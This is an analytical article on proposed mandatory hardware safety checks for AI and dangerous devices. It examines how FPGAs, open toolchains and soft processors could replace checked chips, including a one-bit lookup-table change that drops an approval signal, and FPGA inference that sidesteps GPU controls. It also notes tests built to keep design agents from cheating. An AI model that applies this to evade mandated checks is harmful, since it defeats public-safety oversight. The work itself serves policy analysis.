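# FPGAs and other reprogrammable chips as a way around mandatory safety checks in hardware

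## The proposed safety checks and how programmable chips differ from fixed ones

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a computer chip whose digital circuit is defined by a file loaded after the chip leaves the factory. Engineers use FPGAs in telecommunications equipment, cars, aircraft and industrial machines, often in products that sell too few units to pay for a custom chip. Complex programmable logic devices (CPLDs) are similar but smaller chips. Both matter to AI policy because some researchers want hardware to verify a mathematical proof or a signed permit before it runs a program or drives a machine. Such a safety test is a mandated check if the law requires it. A manufacturer can build one into a chip with a fixed circuit, but it is less clear what a manufacturer could build into a chip whose circuit is loaded later.

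### Hardware that waits for a proof

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes the most far-reaching version of the idea. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro heads a company called Beneficial AI Research. They plan for an adversary that is either an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with at least human ability across most tasks, or a person who uses one to do harm. Testing offers little protection, because such an adversary will look for cases that nobody tested. They argue for proof instead, because no amount of intelligence can prove a false theorem. Proofs are also easy to check, even when they are very hard to find. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, can be written in about 300 lines of Python.

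Their central device is the provable contract, a mechanism in which secure hardware allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification (a rule in mathematical language). The check may involve a full proof or something simpler, such as a cryptographic signature from an authorised body. Hardware is provably compliant if a provable contract governs its operation. The software equivalent is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program of this kind comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, would count as provably compliant if it could run only proof-carrying code that met its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro liken running a non-compliant program on such a chip to building a perpetual motion machine,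 which the laws of physics make impossible.

*Provably safe systems* illustrates the idea with a bioterrorism plot in which a group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory synthesize the DNA and spreads the virus by drone. Provable contracts would impede the plot at each stage. Data-centre GPUs would not run an AI program without a safety certificate, DNA synthesizers would not operate without a proof of safety, and drones would not fly without one. Chip plants would not sell GPUs that lacked the checks. The paper also describes a GPU that stops working unless it receives a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which a regulator could issue to approved projects and withhold from others.

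The proposed policy is modelled on drug approval, but with automatic enforcement. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the law would require all providers of "sufficiently powerful hardware" to ensure that it does not run code without a proof of compliance. Every sensitive device would also need protection, which extends the proposal well beyond data centres. A DNA synthesizer or a drone depends on small, cheap control chips, and any check on the machine's physical actions would have to run on those chips.

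No legislature appears to have made such checks mandatory. Omohundro wrote in *Regulating AGI* (2025) that AI regulation still relied on liability law, under which victims sue after the harm, and that provable contracts were not yet part of the legal system. A related plan, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that verifies how the chip is used and can enforce rules on it. Its developers acknowledge several unsolved technical problems, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the modules "conceptual". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) still treated hardware checks as proposals.

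### The dispute over physical devices

Sceptics of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to establish properties of a design or program, object that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical machines such as DNA synthesizers. Their favourite comparison is the Perseverance Mars rover. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied formal tools to the design of the landing computer, but the result covered only the design's internal logic, not a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. Proving that a synthesizer can never make harmful DNA would be much harder, because it would require a mathematical definition of harm and a model of how an unknown virus behaves in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes of simulated time for one minimal cell.

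The sceptics also argue that, even if the biology were solved, a laboratory that buys a synthesizer with a flawless proof would still need to confirm that the machine on its bench matches the one in the proof. The wiring may differ, a part may be faulty, or someone may have added a back door. Only physical inspection can confirm the match, and inspectors would have to repeat it regularly.

In his reply, Omohundro concedes part of the objection. He does not expect a machine to work out which DNA sequences are dangerous. Instead, a governing body would sign the sequences it judged safe, and the synthesizer would make only those. The proof would then only have to show that the machine cannot operate without a valid signature. To protect the hardware from physical attack, he relies on tamper detection, which *Provably safe systems* sketches. Sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure and the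 like would register an intrusion, and the hardware would erase its cryptographic keys before the intruder could extract them. Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected part of its chips that stores keys, already takes this general approach, though without the proofs. In the discussion beneath Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Omohundro added that any security claim holds only relative to a specified class of attackers. For the most critical infrastructure, he would include every agent that obeys the laws of physics.

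This answers much of the objection about biology, but it is less effective against a laboratory that has physical possession of the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro list a formal theory of provably compliant hardware among their open problems, along with proofs that sensors would detect every physically possible attack. Omohundro also concedes that chip companies have applied formal methods mainly to the correctness of digital circuits, which leaves many kinds of physical attack unaddressed.

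Progress in software has been quick since 2023. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in one year. Progress looks less promising for physical objects. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested, among other projects, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, which is a far simpler object than a DNA synthesizer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a sceptic who had declined to co-author a related paper, bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that no such lock with a verified design and at least three working copies would exist by the end of 2026. The supporter later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

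### Four kinds of chip

Most of this argument depends on a device's circuit staying as the factory built it, which is true of some chips but not others.

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip whose circuit is permanently fixed at the factory. The manufacturer transfers the layout to silicon through a set of masks, and every new design needs a new set. Masks are expensive, so ASICs make sense mainly for long production runs.

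A microcontroller is a small, cheap chip that holds a processor, memory and input/output, and it typically runs a machine such as a pump or a drone's motors. Its circuit is also fixed, so loading a new program changes what the chip does but not the processor itself. A manufacturer could therefore add fixed circuitry that tests each program before the processor starts.

An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of logic blocks and wires with no particular circuit. A configuration file, called a bitstream, defines the circuit. Large FPGAs have millions of programmable elements, according to the textbook *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018).

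A CPLD is smaller, typically equivalent to a few thousand to tens of thousands of logic gates. It usually stores its configuration permanently on the chip, so it works as soon as the power comes on. Its basic block, the macrocell, combines inputs in a set pattern (an OR of several ANDs), whereas an FPGA uses look-up tables.

The term "programmable chip" covers FPGAs and CPLDs but not microcontrollers, because programming a microcontroller does not change its circuit.

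### What the configuration file sets

A look-up table is a small memory that stores the output for every combination of inputs. The inputs form an address, and a selector circuit outputs the bit stored there. The simplest example in *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* has two inputs and four stored bits. The table acts as an AND gate if it stores a 1 for the case where both inputs are 1 and a 0 for the other three cases. Changing the stored bits makes the same silicon act as a different gate.

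A lookup table with k inputs needs 2^k memory cells and can implement any function of those inputs (*Testing and Fault Tolerance Techniques for CNT-Based FPGAs*, 2025). Each cell can independently hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^(2^k) possible functions: 16 for two inputs, 65,536 for four, and about 1.8 × 10^19 for six.

A lookup table's output depends only on its current inputs. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) describes lookup tables as usually paired with flip-flops, each of which stores one bit in step with the chip's clock. Flip-flops let a circuit keep track of its state and work through a sequence of steps. Many FPGAs also include ready-made multipliers and larger blocks of memory.

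The wiring is programmable too. Channels of wire run between the blocks, and additional configuration bits open or close the switches where the channels meet. A single file therefore sets both what each table computes and which signals reach it.

How long a configuration lasts depends on the memory that holds it. Many FPGAs use static random-access memory (SRAM), which is volatile, meaning it loses its contents without power. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) explains that the configuration file must therefore be kept in a separate memory, from which circuitry on the FPGA loads it at every start. Other FPGAs use flash memory, which keeps the configuration on the chip without power and can be rewritten. *Multigrid Solvers in Reconfigurable Hardware* (2019) also lists antifuses, tiny links that programming turns into permanent connections. An antifuse chip can be configured only once and is then as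 unchangeable as an ASIC, but the person who programmed it, rather than the factory, chose its circuit.

### A motor, four conditions and one bit

A machine's motor might be allowed to run only if four signals are all 1: "approved", "start", "door closed" and "temperature safe". The "approved" signal is 1 when a mandated check has succeeded. A single four-input lookup table can enforce the rule.

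In AMD's *Primitive*, the chip company's reference entry for such a table, the inputs run from I0 to I3 and the stored bits from 0 to 15. Let "approved" be I3, the highest input, followed by "start", "door closed" and "temperature safe" in that order. The row that the table reads is then

row = 8 × approved + 4 × start + 2 × door closed + 1 × temperature safe.

When all four signals are 1, the row number is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15. The motor should run only in that row, so bit 15 is 1 and the other fifteen bits are 0. Written from bit 15 down to bit 0, the setting is 1000 0000 0000 0000, or 0x8000 in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits. AMD gives the same pattern for a six-input AND gate, with a 1 in the top position followed by 63 zeros.

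A table without the approval check would run the motor whenever the other three signals are 1. It needs a 1 in row 15 and another in row 7, where "approved" is 0 and the rest are 1. Its 16 bits are 1000 0000 1000 0000, or 0x8080.

| Row | Approved | Start, door closed, temperature safe | Output with 0x8000 | Output with 0x8080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0 | at least one is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | all are 1 | 0 | 1 |
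| 8 to 14 | 1 | at least one is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | all are 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two settings differ in one of sixteen bits. The silicon is identical, and the two machines behave the same way when approval is granted.

A single table prevents the motor from running without approval if and only if rows 0 to 7 all hold 0. The other eight bits can take any value, so 2^8 = 256 of the 65,536 possible functions meet this condition. An inspector who could read the table and knew which signal arrived at which input could check this quickly. Real designs are harder to check because a safeguard may extend over many tables, and other bits in the file determine whether the wire at I3 carries the true result of the check.

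### Control at the factory and control at loading

The factory is the natural place to enforce a rule on an ASIC. If the masks contain the four-input AND gate, every copy of the chip has it, so an inspector who approves the design approves the whole production run, barring manufacturing faults. An owner might replace the chip but cannot change its circuitry. Similar enforcement is possible on a microcontroller, because the circuitry that tests each program can be part of the fixed silicon.

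The factory that makes a programmable chip builds the tables, the wires and the loading circuitry, but not the circuit that will drive the motor. Someone else chooses that circuit, perhaps years later and in another country, and can change it if the chip stores it in SRAM or flash. A rule applied at the factory therefore governs the silicon but not the circuit, so the finished machine could still contain 0x8080 even if the manufacturer complied fully.

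The 2023 proposal would forbid hardware from running code that doesn't carry a proof. Read literally, the rule would not cover the motor table, which has no processor and no instructions. Legislators could define a configuration file as code, but the check would then have to take place when the file is loaded, and the proof would have to describe a circuit.

This kind of load-time control is possible in principle, because the loading circuitry is fixed and a factory can build a test into it. *Trojan Awakener* describes loading circuitry that decrypts the file as it loads. A chip that accepted only files with an authorised signature would come close to what Tegmark and Omohundro mean by provably compliant hardware. Someone would still have to decide which circuits to sign, and for a general-purpose chip that means judging designs from every industry that buys it.

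Without such a test, the sceptics' question about the machine on the bench is harder to answer. An inspector has to establish only once that an ASIC's silicon matches the proof. An SRAM-based FPGA loads its circuit afresh at each start, so the circuit may be wrong even if the silicon matches perfectly. Tamper sensors do not solve this problem, because loading a file is ordinary use of the chip and involves no intrusion. Omohundro wants the check to be integral to the way the machine operates. That would help where the rest of the machine depends on something that only the guarded chip holds, such as a cryptographic key, but most existing machines were not designed that way. A new rule would also not change the chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that older AI chips will go on running for years with few or no guarantees, and the same would be true of FPGAs sold before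 any load-time test became compulsory.

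## How a design becomes a working circuit

Engineers usually write a description of the circuit and use software called a toolchain to convert it into a configuration file, rather than setting the file's individual bits themselves. A legislator who finds that a rule applied at the chip factory doesn't cover the circuit might try to regulate the toolchain instead. Whether this would work depends on who controls each step of the conversion and how many toolchains can do it.

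### From written description to running chip

The description is usually in a hardware description language such as Verilog. It looks like a computer program, but its lines describe parts of a circuit that all operate at once. Most engineers work at the register-transfer level (RTL), which Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *BEHAVE*, define as a specification of the circuit's logic and of how its stored state changes, usually in step with a clock. The motor rule takes one line:

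`assign motor = approved & start & door_closed & temperature_safe;`

Synthesis turns this text into a netlist, a list of look-up tables, flip-flops and the connections between them. The motor rule becomes a single table with the setting 0x8000. Synthesis also deletes logic that affects no output. Mender's *Building and packaging FPGA bitstreams for the Zynq-7000 (without Vivado!)*, a tutorial for users of a remote-update system, marks one block "keep" to prevent this. A law that only required every design to contain a checking block would achieve little, because synthesis could remove a block that controlled nothing.

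Placement assigns each lookup table to a position on the chip, and routing chooses the wires and switches that connect them. Both need a database of the chip's layout and a constraints file that ties signals to pins. In the tutorial's circuit, which blinks four lights, the clock enters at pin H16. The pin list depends on the circuit board around the chip. The software cannot inspect that board, so it cannot determine whether the signal named "approved" comes from a real check.

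The timing check comes next. A signal must get through its tables and wires before the next tick of the clock. The time to spare is the slack, and negative slack means that the signal arrives late. Gu, Youngman and colleagues (2026), in *LATCH*, estimate the highest workable clock speed from the clock period T and the worst slack in the design, both in nanoseconds:

maximum frequency = 1000 / (T − worst slack) MHz.

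*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes a processor that had to run at 130.137 MHz, a period of 7.684 ns. One change produced a slack of −0.291 ns, which by this formula limits the clock to 1000 / 7.975, or about 125.4 MHz. After a revision, the final design met the target with 0.003 ns to spare. Designers can ignore a failed timing check at their own risk. In 2019, YosysHQ's *nextpnr*, an open tool for placement and routing, gained an option that turns the failure into a warning.

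The toolchain then writes the configuration file. The file for the four blinking lights is about 4 MB because it configures the whole programmable part of the chip, including what the design doesn't use. Its header gives the design's name, the chip, the date and the time. The tutorial's last step strips this header to suit the Linux operating system, so the chip never receives it.

An SRAM-based FPGA can receive a new file without a restart. The Zynq-7000, for example, has an ordinary processor beside its programmable logic, and Linux running on that processor can load a file at any time. Mender, an update tool, distributes such files over a network. Many FPGAs also allow partial reconfiguration, in which a smaller file rewrites one region of the chip while the rest keeps working. A check that ran only at power-on would miss any circuit loaded later.

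| Step | Who controls it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The designer | Source text, often with a history of changes |
| Synthesis | The designer, using the toolchain maker's software | Netlist |
| Placement and routing | The designer, using a chip database from the vendor or an open project | Routed design; Vivado can store it with the netlist as a "checkpoint" |
| Timing check | The designer, who decides whether to accept the result | Timing report |
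| Configuration file | The designer, using software that knows the chip's file format | The file and its header |
| Loading at power-on | Whoever maintains the machine, within limits the chipmaker built in | Often only the stored file; an update server may log the version |
| Partial reconfiguration | Whoever maintains the machine, or software inside it | None, unless the designer adds a log |

Most of these records are stored on the designer's computer, and a regulator would see them only if a law or contract required the designer to hand them over.

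### Vendor tools and open tools

Most designers get the toolchain from the company that made the chip. AMD's Vivado, Altera's Quartus and the tools from Lattice and Gowin each support only their maker's products. Mender describes Vivado as a multi-gigabyte installation with a licensed flow. Vendors commonly offer free software for smaller chips, charge for software that supports the largest ones, and ask users to register before downloading. AMD has long checked the names and addresses of people who download Vivado, to comply with US export rules. These controls affect who gets the software but include no check on what people design with it.

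Open toolchains need no vendor licence or account. Yosys performs synthesis, nextpnr performs placement and routing, and a separate project for each chip family usually supplies the format of the configuration file. The format was the main obstacle, because manufacturers generally don't publish it. Project IceStorm, which documents the format for Lattice's iCE40 chips, made its first release in March 2015 and had a complete open flow two months later. Its developers chose a chip that came on a $22 board so that others could afford to follow them. Hackaday's *Reverse Engineering Lattice's ICE40 FPGA Bitstream* describes a demonstration in which they turned Verilog into a configuration file and then back into Verilog. Project X-Ray has since documented the format for AMD's larger 7-series chips.

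In March 2019, nextpnr supported only the iCE40 fully, with experimental support for Lattice's ECP5. Bodenmann (2026), in *devel/nextpnr*, an update notice for the FreeBSD operating system, gives a much longer list for version 0.10:

| Chipmaker | Families | Open support in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | iCE40, ECP5, Nexus | Supported |
| Lattice | MachXO2 | Experimental |
| Gowin | LittleBee, Aurora V | Supported |
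| Cologne Chip | GateMate | Supported |
| NanoXplore | NG-Ultra | Supported, except for the final file |
| Altera | Cyclone V | Experimental |
| AMD | 7-series | Experimental |

According to nextpnr's build instructions, support for Nexus is still experimental, and only NanoXplore's own Impulse tool can create the final file for the NG-Ultra. Other open projects support additional chips. openXC7 packages a separate version of nextpnr for AMD's Kintex-7, Artix-7, Spartan-7 and Zynq-7000 chips, and the blinking-light tutorial used it from start to finish without any AMD software. F4PGA's *Innovate by reaching for the open source FPGA tooling* adds QuickLogic's EOS S3.

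Gowin's chips have the most mature open tools after Lattice's, according to NLnet's *Apicula GW5A 60k & 138k*. In June 2026 NLnet, a foundation that funds open-source software, began paying for Apicula, the open-tool project for Gowin chips, to cover larger chips. NLnet makes such grants partly for security, arguing that designers who can avoid the vendor's tool no longer have to trust that it adds no back door.

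The list has no AMD generation after the 7-series and nothing from Altera except Cyclone V. Designers who use either company's newest and largest chips still depend on that company's software.

### What AI systems can design

Free software is of little use to someone who cannot design a circuit, but AI systems have made that skill much easier to acquire. In June 2025, *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) reported that the best language models solved no more than 34% of its code-generation problems on the first attempt. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 Terra scored 95.7% on one category of the same benchmark. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the newer models could test and revise their work over up to 60 turns, and the researchers had resolved inconsistencies in the specifications. On the researchers' own set of 60 harder tasks, GPT-5.6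 Terra scored 85.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 88.3%. Humans reviewed the task descriptions but did not help with the designs.

Some capable models are also small enough to run privately. Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download, scored 55.0% on the harder tasks and 75.0% after further training. *Kolpona* (2026) ran a modified version of the same model on a single consumer graphics card. An AI company could refuse to help with designs that omit a mandated check, but it could not make a model on someone else's computer do the same.

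AI agents have moved from short exercises to designing whole processors. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor, and it produced a complete chip layout in 12 hours without human help. The design reached 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz they had requested, and its benchmark score was roughly the same as a low-end Intel processor's from 2011. The layout was for an ASIC, and the results come from design software, not a manufactured chip.

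Itoh and Kadomoto ran their processor on an AMD Artix-7 FPGA. A human set the goals, proposed the broad direction, approved work and decided when to stop, while AI agents wrote and tested all the RTL. The records for three of the improvements contain 11 human messages. The agents ran 115 simulations, 40 FPGA builds and 4 tests on the board. Per clock cycle, the processor is 12% faster on a standard benchmark than the best published open design in their comparison, but it uses more than twice as many look-up tables.

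In the most ambitious project, *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), agents improved an open-source processor that people had developed for more than a decade. In under a month, without human intervention, the agents made it 2.34 times faster on a large set of test programs, but it took up 33% more chip area. The researchers had already spent many months building the automated process and the tests that kept the agents from cheating.

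People in these projects spent most of their effort stating the goal and building reliable tests. A controller for a pump or a motor is far simpler than any of these processors, so having to write RTL is unlikely by itself to stop many people from replacing such a controller.

### Timing, debugging and boards

Getting the timing right still takes expertise. Gu and colleagues tested seven language models on sixteen FPGA designs. When the models chose from nine procedures written by engineers, 98.2% of attempts produced a working design. The rate fell to 71.4% when the models issued individual commands to the design software, and to 17.9% when they built their own procedures. Much of the success therefore came from the engineers' knowledge. But that knowledge is easy to copy once it is written down, and Gu and colleagues have published their framework. Using repeated attempts and notes from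 earlier trials, their system raised clock speeds by an average of 20.3%.

Krishna and colleagues' agent made a more basic mistake. At one point it assumed that fewer dependent lines of Verilog would mean a shorter delay, as if the code were ordinary software. Timing reports eventually led it to drop that assumption, but the team still considers experienced chip architects essential.

Debugging gets harder as a design grows. In *HWE-Bench*, Cui, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 417 real bugs from six open-source hardware projects, each with a bug report and the full code. The best agent fixed 70.7% of them, including 97.1% of those in one small processor but only 64.1% of those in OpenTitan, a large security chip. When agents failed, they had not found the fault, had misunderstood how the hardware behaved, or had changed one file without making the matching change in another.

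Some faults appear only on the physical chip or after a long run. One version of Itoh and Kadomoto's processor looked faster in a 10-iteration test but took about 10% more clock cycles over 8,000 iterations, because it became permanently slower at iteration 238. Running it on the FPGA revealed the problem more than three hours before a full simulation did. The blinking-light tutorial warns that a design missing one block passes every software step but freezes the Zynq's processor as soon as loading starts.

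An FPGA also needs a circuit board that supplies power and a clock and connects it to sensors and motors. Automated routing of the copper tracks on these boards has improved, but is unreliable on difficult ones. The AI system in *PCBRouteAgent* (2026) produced clean results for 94.9%, 100% and 40% of boards in three sets of real designs, and left an average of 6.3 rule violations per board in the last set. Even when it fully connected a board, it could mishandle differential pairs, two wires that carry one signal between them. Ready-made development boards avoid much of this work, and the Tokyo processor and the blinking lights each ran on one. Connecting such a board to a particular machine still takes someone who understands that machine's voltages, connectors and sensors.

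### Design software as a point of control

A rule on design software could require toolchain makers to withhold the configuration file unless the design included a working version of the mandated check. The rule would be most effective where only the vendor's software can produce that file, which is the case for AMD's generations after the 7-series, most of Altera's range and NanoXplore's NG-Ultra. Some of these chips are very large, including AMD's VU19P, which the open tools do not list. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues moved to a board with that chip as their processor grew.

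A rule that covered only vendors' software would be weakest for small chips, where open tools are most mature. A designer could choose an iCE40, an ECP5 or a small Gowin chip and never use regulated software. This is a problem for the proposal to put checks in drones and DNA synthesizers, because controlling a motor or a valve seldom takes a large FPGA.

Legislators could extend the rule to the open projects, but the file formats are already public, so anyone with the documentation can write a new tool or maintain an old one in another country. Manufacturers cannot solve this by changing the formats, because the loading circuitry in chips already sold will still accept the old ones. A ban would also deprive honest designers of the protection against back doors that NLnet wants to give them.

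Existing copies of the tools cause a similar problem. Edapack's *Supported Backends* describes ready-built versions of nextpnr that include their chip databases, so most need no outside data to run. Debian's *accepted nextpnr 010 3 source amd64 all into unstable* (2026) records nextpnr's entry into the development branch of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. The blinking-light tutorial fixes its whole toolchain to one exact copy, which is good engineering practice but would also preserve a version from before any new rule. Vendor software has the same weakness to a lesser degree. AMD could add a check to the next release of Vivado, but older installed copies would lack it.

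Even a toolchain that everyone had to use could not always determine from the design alone whether a circuit was unlawful. The table setting 0x8080 is unlawful only if the chip drives a regulated machine and the fourth input carries the approval signal. The same setting could have a legitimate use in a lift or a washing machine. The software would have to rely on the user's account of what the chip was for, and someone trying to avoid the check would give a false one.

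The rule could still help companies that intend to comply. Vendor software could warn them about a missing check and keep a record for auditors. The open flow for the Zynq-7000 produces a byte-identical file from the same source and tools, so an inspector could rebuild a declared design and compare the result with the file in the machine. Stopping anyone else would require the chip itself to check each file for an authorised signature.

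## What programmable chips can replace, and at what cost

Requiring a signature test in every programmable chip would affect a great many users, so it matters how well a programmable chip without the test could replace a regulated chip. Someone trying to avoid a mandated check might replace the microcontroller that drives a machine or the GPUs that run an AI model. A replacement for the microcontroller can cost a few dollars. Replacing GPUs takes boards or servers that cost thousands of dollars, and it works much better for running a finished model than for training a new one.

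### Replacing a machine's controller

An engineer can describe a machine's control logic directly as a circuit, as with the motor rule, or load a soft processor, which is built from the chip's configurable logic and runs ordinary software. Many published soft processors are free and use RISC-V, an open instruction set that standard compilers support, so the person writing the control program needs little knowledge of circuits.

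SERV, one of the smallest designs, works on one bit per clock cycle, while most processors of its type work on 32. SERV's *Datasheet* lists its size as 198 look-up tables on a Lattice iCE40 and 125 on an AMD Artix-7, which needs fewer because its tables have six inputs instead of four. SERV can still run Zephyr, a small operating system for embedded devices.

Larger soft processors are faster. The chip-design platform Efabless published a comparison, apparently based on AMD's Kintex-7 family, that includes three of the best-known designs:

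| Soft processor | Look-up tables | Instructions per clock cycle | Highest clock speed | Million instructions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERV | 217 | 1/32 | 367 MHz | about 11 |
| PicoRV32 | 1,291 | 1/4 | 309 MHz | about 77 |
| VexRiscv | 1,993 | 1 | 214 MHz | about 214 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. These sizes depend heavily on the options chosen. PicoRV32, for example, ranges from 750 to 2,000 lookup tables, and a minimal VexRiscv takes about 500 on an Artix-7.

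On chips with four-input tables, the same processor needs roughly 1.6 times as many. That is the ratio between SERV's two figures, and SpinalHDL, the project behind VexRiscv, reports a similar one for its newer VexiiRiscv (1,987 tables on an older Altera chip and 1,182 on an Artix-7). Applying the ratio to the larger designs gives an estimate of how much of a small FPGA each would fill:

| Chip | Look-up tables | SERV | PicoRV32 | VexRiscv |
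|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice iCE40 HX1K | 1,280 | 15% | too large | too large |
| Lattice iCE40 UP5K | 5,280 | 4% | 39% | 60% |
| Gowin GW1NR-9 | 8,640 | 2% | 24% | 37% |
| AMD Artix-7 35T | 20,800 | 0.6% | 6% | 10% |

The HX1K is the chip on the $22 board that Project IceStorm's developers chose in 2015. Before the 2026 shortage raised prices, the Lattice and Gowin chips in the table usually cost less than about $10 each in modest quantities, and the Artix-7 cost several times as much. A CPLD is generally too small for a useful processor and its memory, but it can hold the motor rule or a simple sequence of steps.

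Programmable chips often run out of memory before they run out of logic. *SoC (System on Chip) wrapping the SERV RISC-V soft processor*, a project on an iCE40 board, runs its program directly from a separate flash chip, a common and inexpensive part, to provide more room for programs and data than the basic SERV system offered.

Speed is a limit for some machines. If a motor controller must update its output 20,000 times a second, SERV at its top speed executes about 570 instructions per update, and VexRiscv about 10,700. Both run considerably slower on a small, cheap chip. However, a designer can put the time-critical steps in a dedicated circuit beside the processor, which isn't possible on a microcontroller.

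Manufacturers already use FPGAs this way. Cai (2026), in *交付周期从8至12周拉长至约52周* in China's *National Business Daily*, reports that the Chinese chipmaker Anlogic expected its first-half 2026 revenue to rise by 84% to 101%. Anlogic attributed the rise mainly to industrial customers, including makers of motion controls and servo motors, and to a recovery in telecommunications. Electronic Design's *8 FPGA Standouts at electronica 2026* (2026) covers demonstrations of FPGA motor control and robotic hands at a trade fair that November.

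### What the chip does not supply

A controller is only one part of a machine. An FPGA's pins carry a few milliamps at a few volts, so driving a motor or heater takes separate power electronics. The chip has no sensors, and most small FPGAs also lack an analogue-to-digital converter, which turns a varying voltage from a thermometer or pressure gauge into numbers. Many microcontrollers include a converter, as do some larger FPGAs, including AMD's 7-series.

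These parts are cheap, no mandate proposed so far would restrict them, and most would already be in the machine when its controller is replaced. It is harder to reproduce the information built into the original controller: which signal operates which valve, how the manufacturer calibrated the pumps, and what order the steps must follow. An engineer could work this out for a washing machine by observing it. But a DNA synthesizer depends on precise chemistry, and a replacement controller that got the timing wrong would produce useless DNA.

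A manufacturer can also make the controller harder to replace by designing other parts to require a key that only the original controller holds. Anyone who installed a new chip would then have to replace the pumps or reagent cartridges too, but the feature would make every part involved more expensive.

Ordinary microcontrollers without any check are an easier substitute than FPGAs. Billions are already in circulation, often sold for less than a dollar each, and they usually come with the memory and converters that an FPGA lacks. Programmable chips become important only once a mandate has covered new microcontrollers and the old stock has become scarce. They would then be a continuing source of new, unchecked controllers, and rules for microcontrollers alone would not apply to them.

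### Running a language model

AI accelerators are much harder to replace. When a language model answers a single user, it generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read essentially all the weights, the numbers that training has set, from memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read them, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

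An FPGA's small arithmetic capacity matters less here because the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. Some FPGA boards have the same kind of high-bandwidth memory as data-centre GPUs, though less of it.

*Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the clearest comparisons between an FPGA and a GPU, because the GPU ran well-optimised software and both chips read the same compressed weights. Most of the team works for HyperAccel, a South Korean company that develops AI inference hardware. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on an AMD Alveo U55C, an FPGA board with a memory bandwidth of 460 GB/s. Each token required reading 6.73 GB, which limited the board to about 68 tokens per second. It reached 36.8, or 54% of that limit, at 67 watts. Part of the shortfall came from steps that don't involve reading weights, such as choosing the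 next token.

An Nvidia A40, a GPU from 2020, was 2.1 times as fast on this model with a short context (the text the model has to take into account). Across the models that Yang and colleagues tested, it was on average 2.7 times as fast with a short context and 4.2 times as fast with a context of 16,000 tokens. But the GPU drew far more power, and with a short context it used on average 1.75 times as much energy per token as the FPGA. The FPGA used less energy per token in every case except one. Anyone who cares more about avoiding a check than about speed could accept these results, since 36.8 tokens per second is faster than most people read.

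Other researchers have reported that FPGAs are faster than GPUs, but the comparison depends on the software that the GPU runs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that an FPGA design called FlightLLM has 1.2 times the throughput of an Nvidia A100 on a 7-billion-parameter model. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LUT-LLM*, found that an A100 with up-to-date software was between 2 and 6.37 times as fast as leading FPGA designs, including FlightLLM.

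He and colleagues then tried to restore the FPGA's advantage by replacing most multiplications with stored answers. Their method groups the model's numbers into pairs and replaces each pair with the nearest one in a short list. Because the lists are short, the chip can store the product of every combination in advance and look it up. For example, the pair (6, 3) might become (6, 2). With the weights (1, 3), the stored answer is then 6 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 12, while the exact answer is 15. The FPGA holds these answers in its dedicated memory blocks and in some of its logic look-up tables, which can also serve as small memories.

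The errors have a modest effect overall. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 33.1% to 30.8%. An AMD V80 board generated text 1.10 times as fast as an A100 running a 4-bit version of the model, and used at most about a third of the energy. The speed advantage may not hold for larger models, since He and colleagues estimate that the V80 would run a 32-billion-parameter model at only 0.8 times the speed of an A100 using 4-bit weights.

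The results in *FlexLLM* (2026) also favour FPGAs, at least for long answers. An AMD U280 running Llama-3.2-1B, compressed to mostly 4-bit numbers, generated text 1.64 times as fast as an A100 running the uncompressed model. The A100 was clearly better at reading long prompts, because a chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so arithmetic capacity limits its speed. Without a technique for condensing the text, the U280 would take more than an hour to read a 64,000-token prompt.

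In the most striking result, from *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), an FPGA generated 643 tokens per second, compared with 407 for an Nvidia RTX 5090, a high-end consumer GPU. But the model had an unusual design intended for low-energy hardware, and the FPGA used integers while the GPU used 32-bit floating-point numbers, so this is not a good reason to expect similar results from a standard model.

| Model | Device | Tokens per second | Power | Memory bandwidth |
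|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, partly 4-bit | AMD U55C (FPGA) | 36.8 | 67 W | 460 GB/s |
| Same | Nvidia A40 (GPU) | about 77 | up to 300 W | 696 GB/s |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mostly 4-bit | AMD U280 (FPGA) | about 144 | up to 225 W | 460 GB/s |
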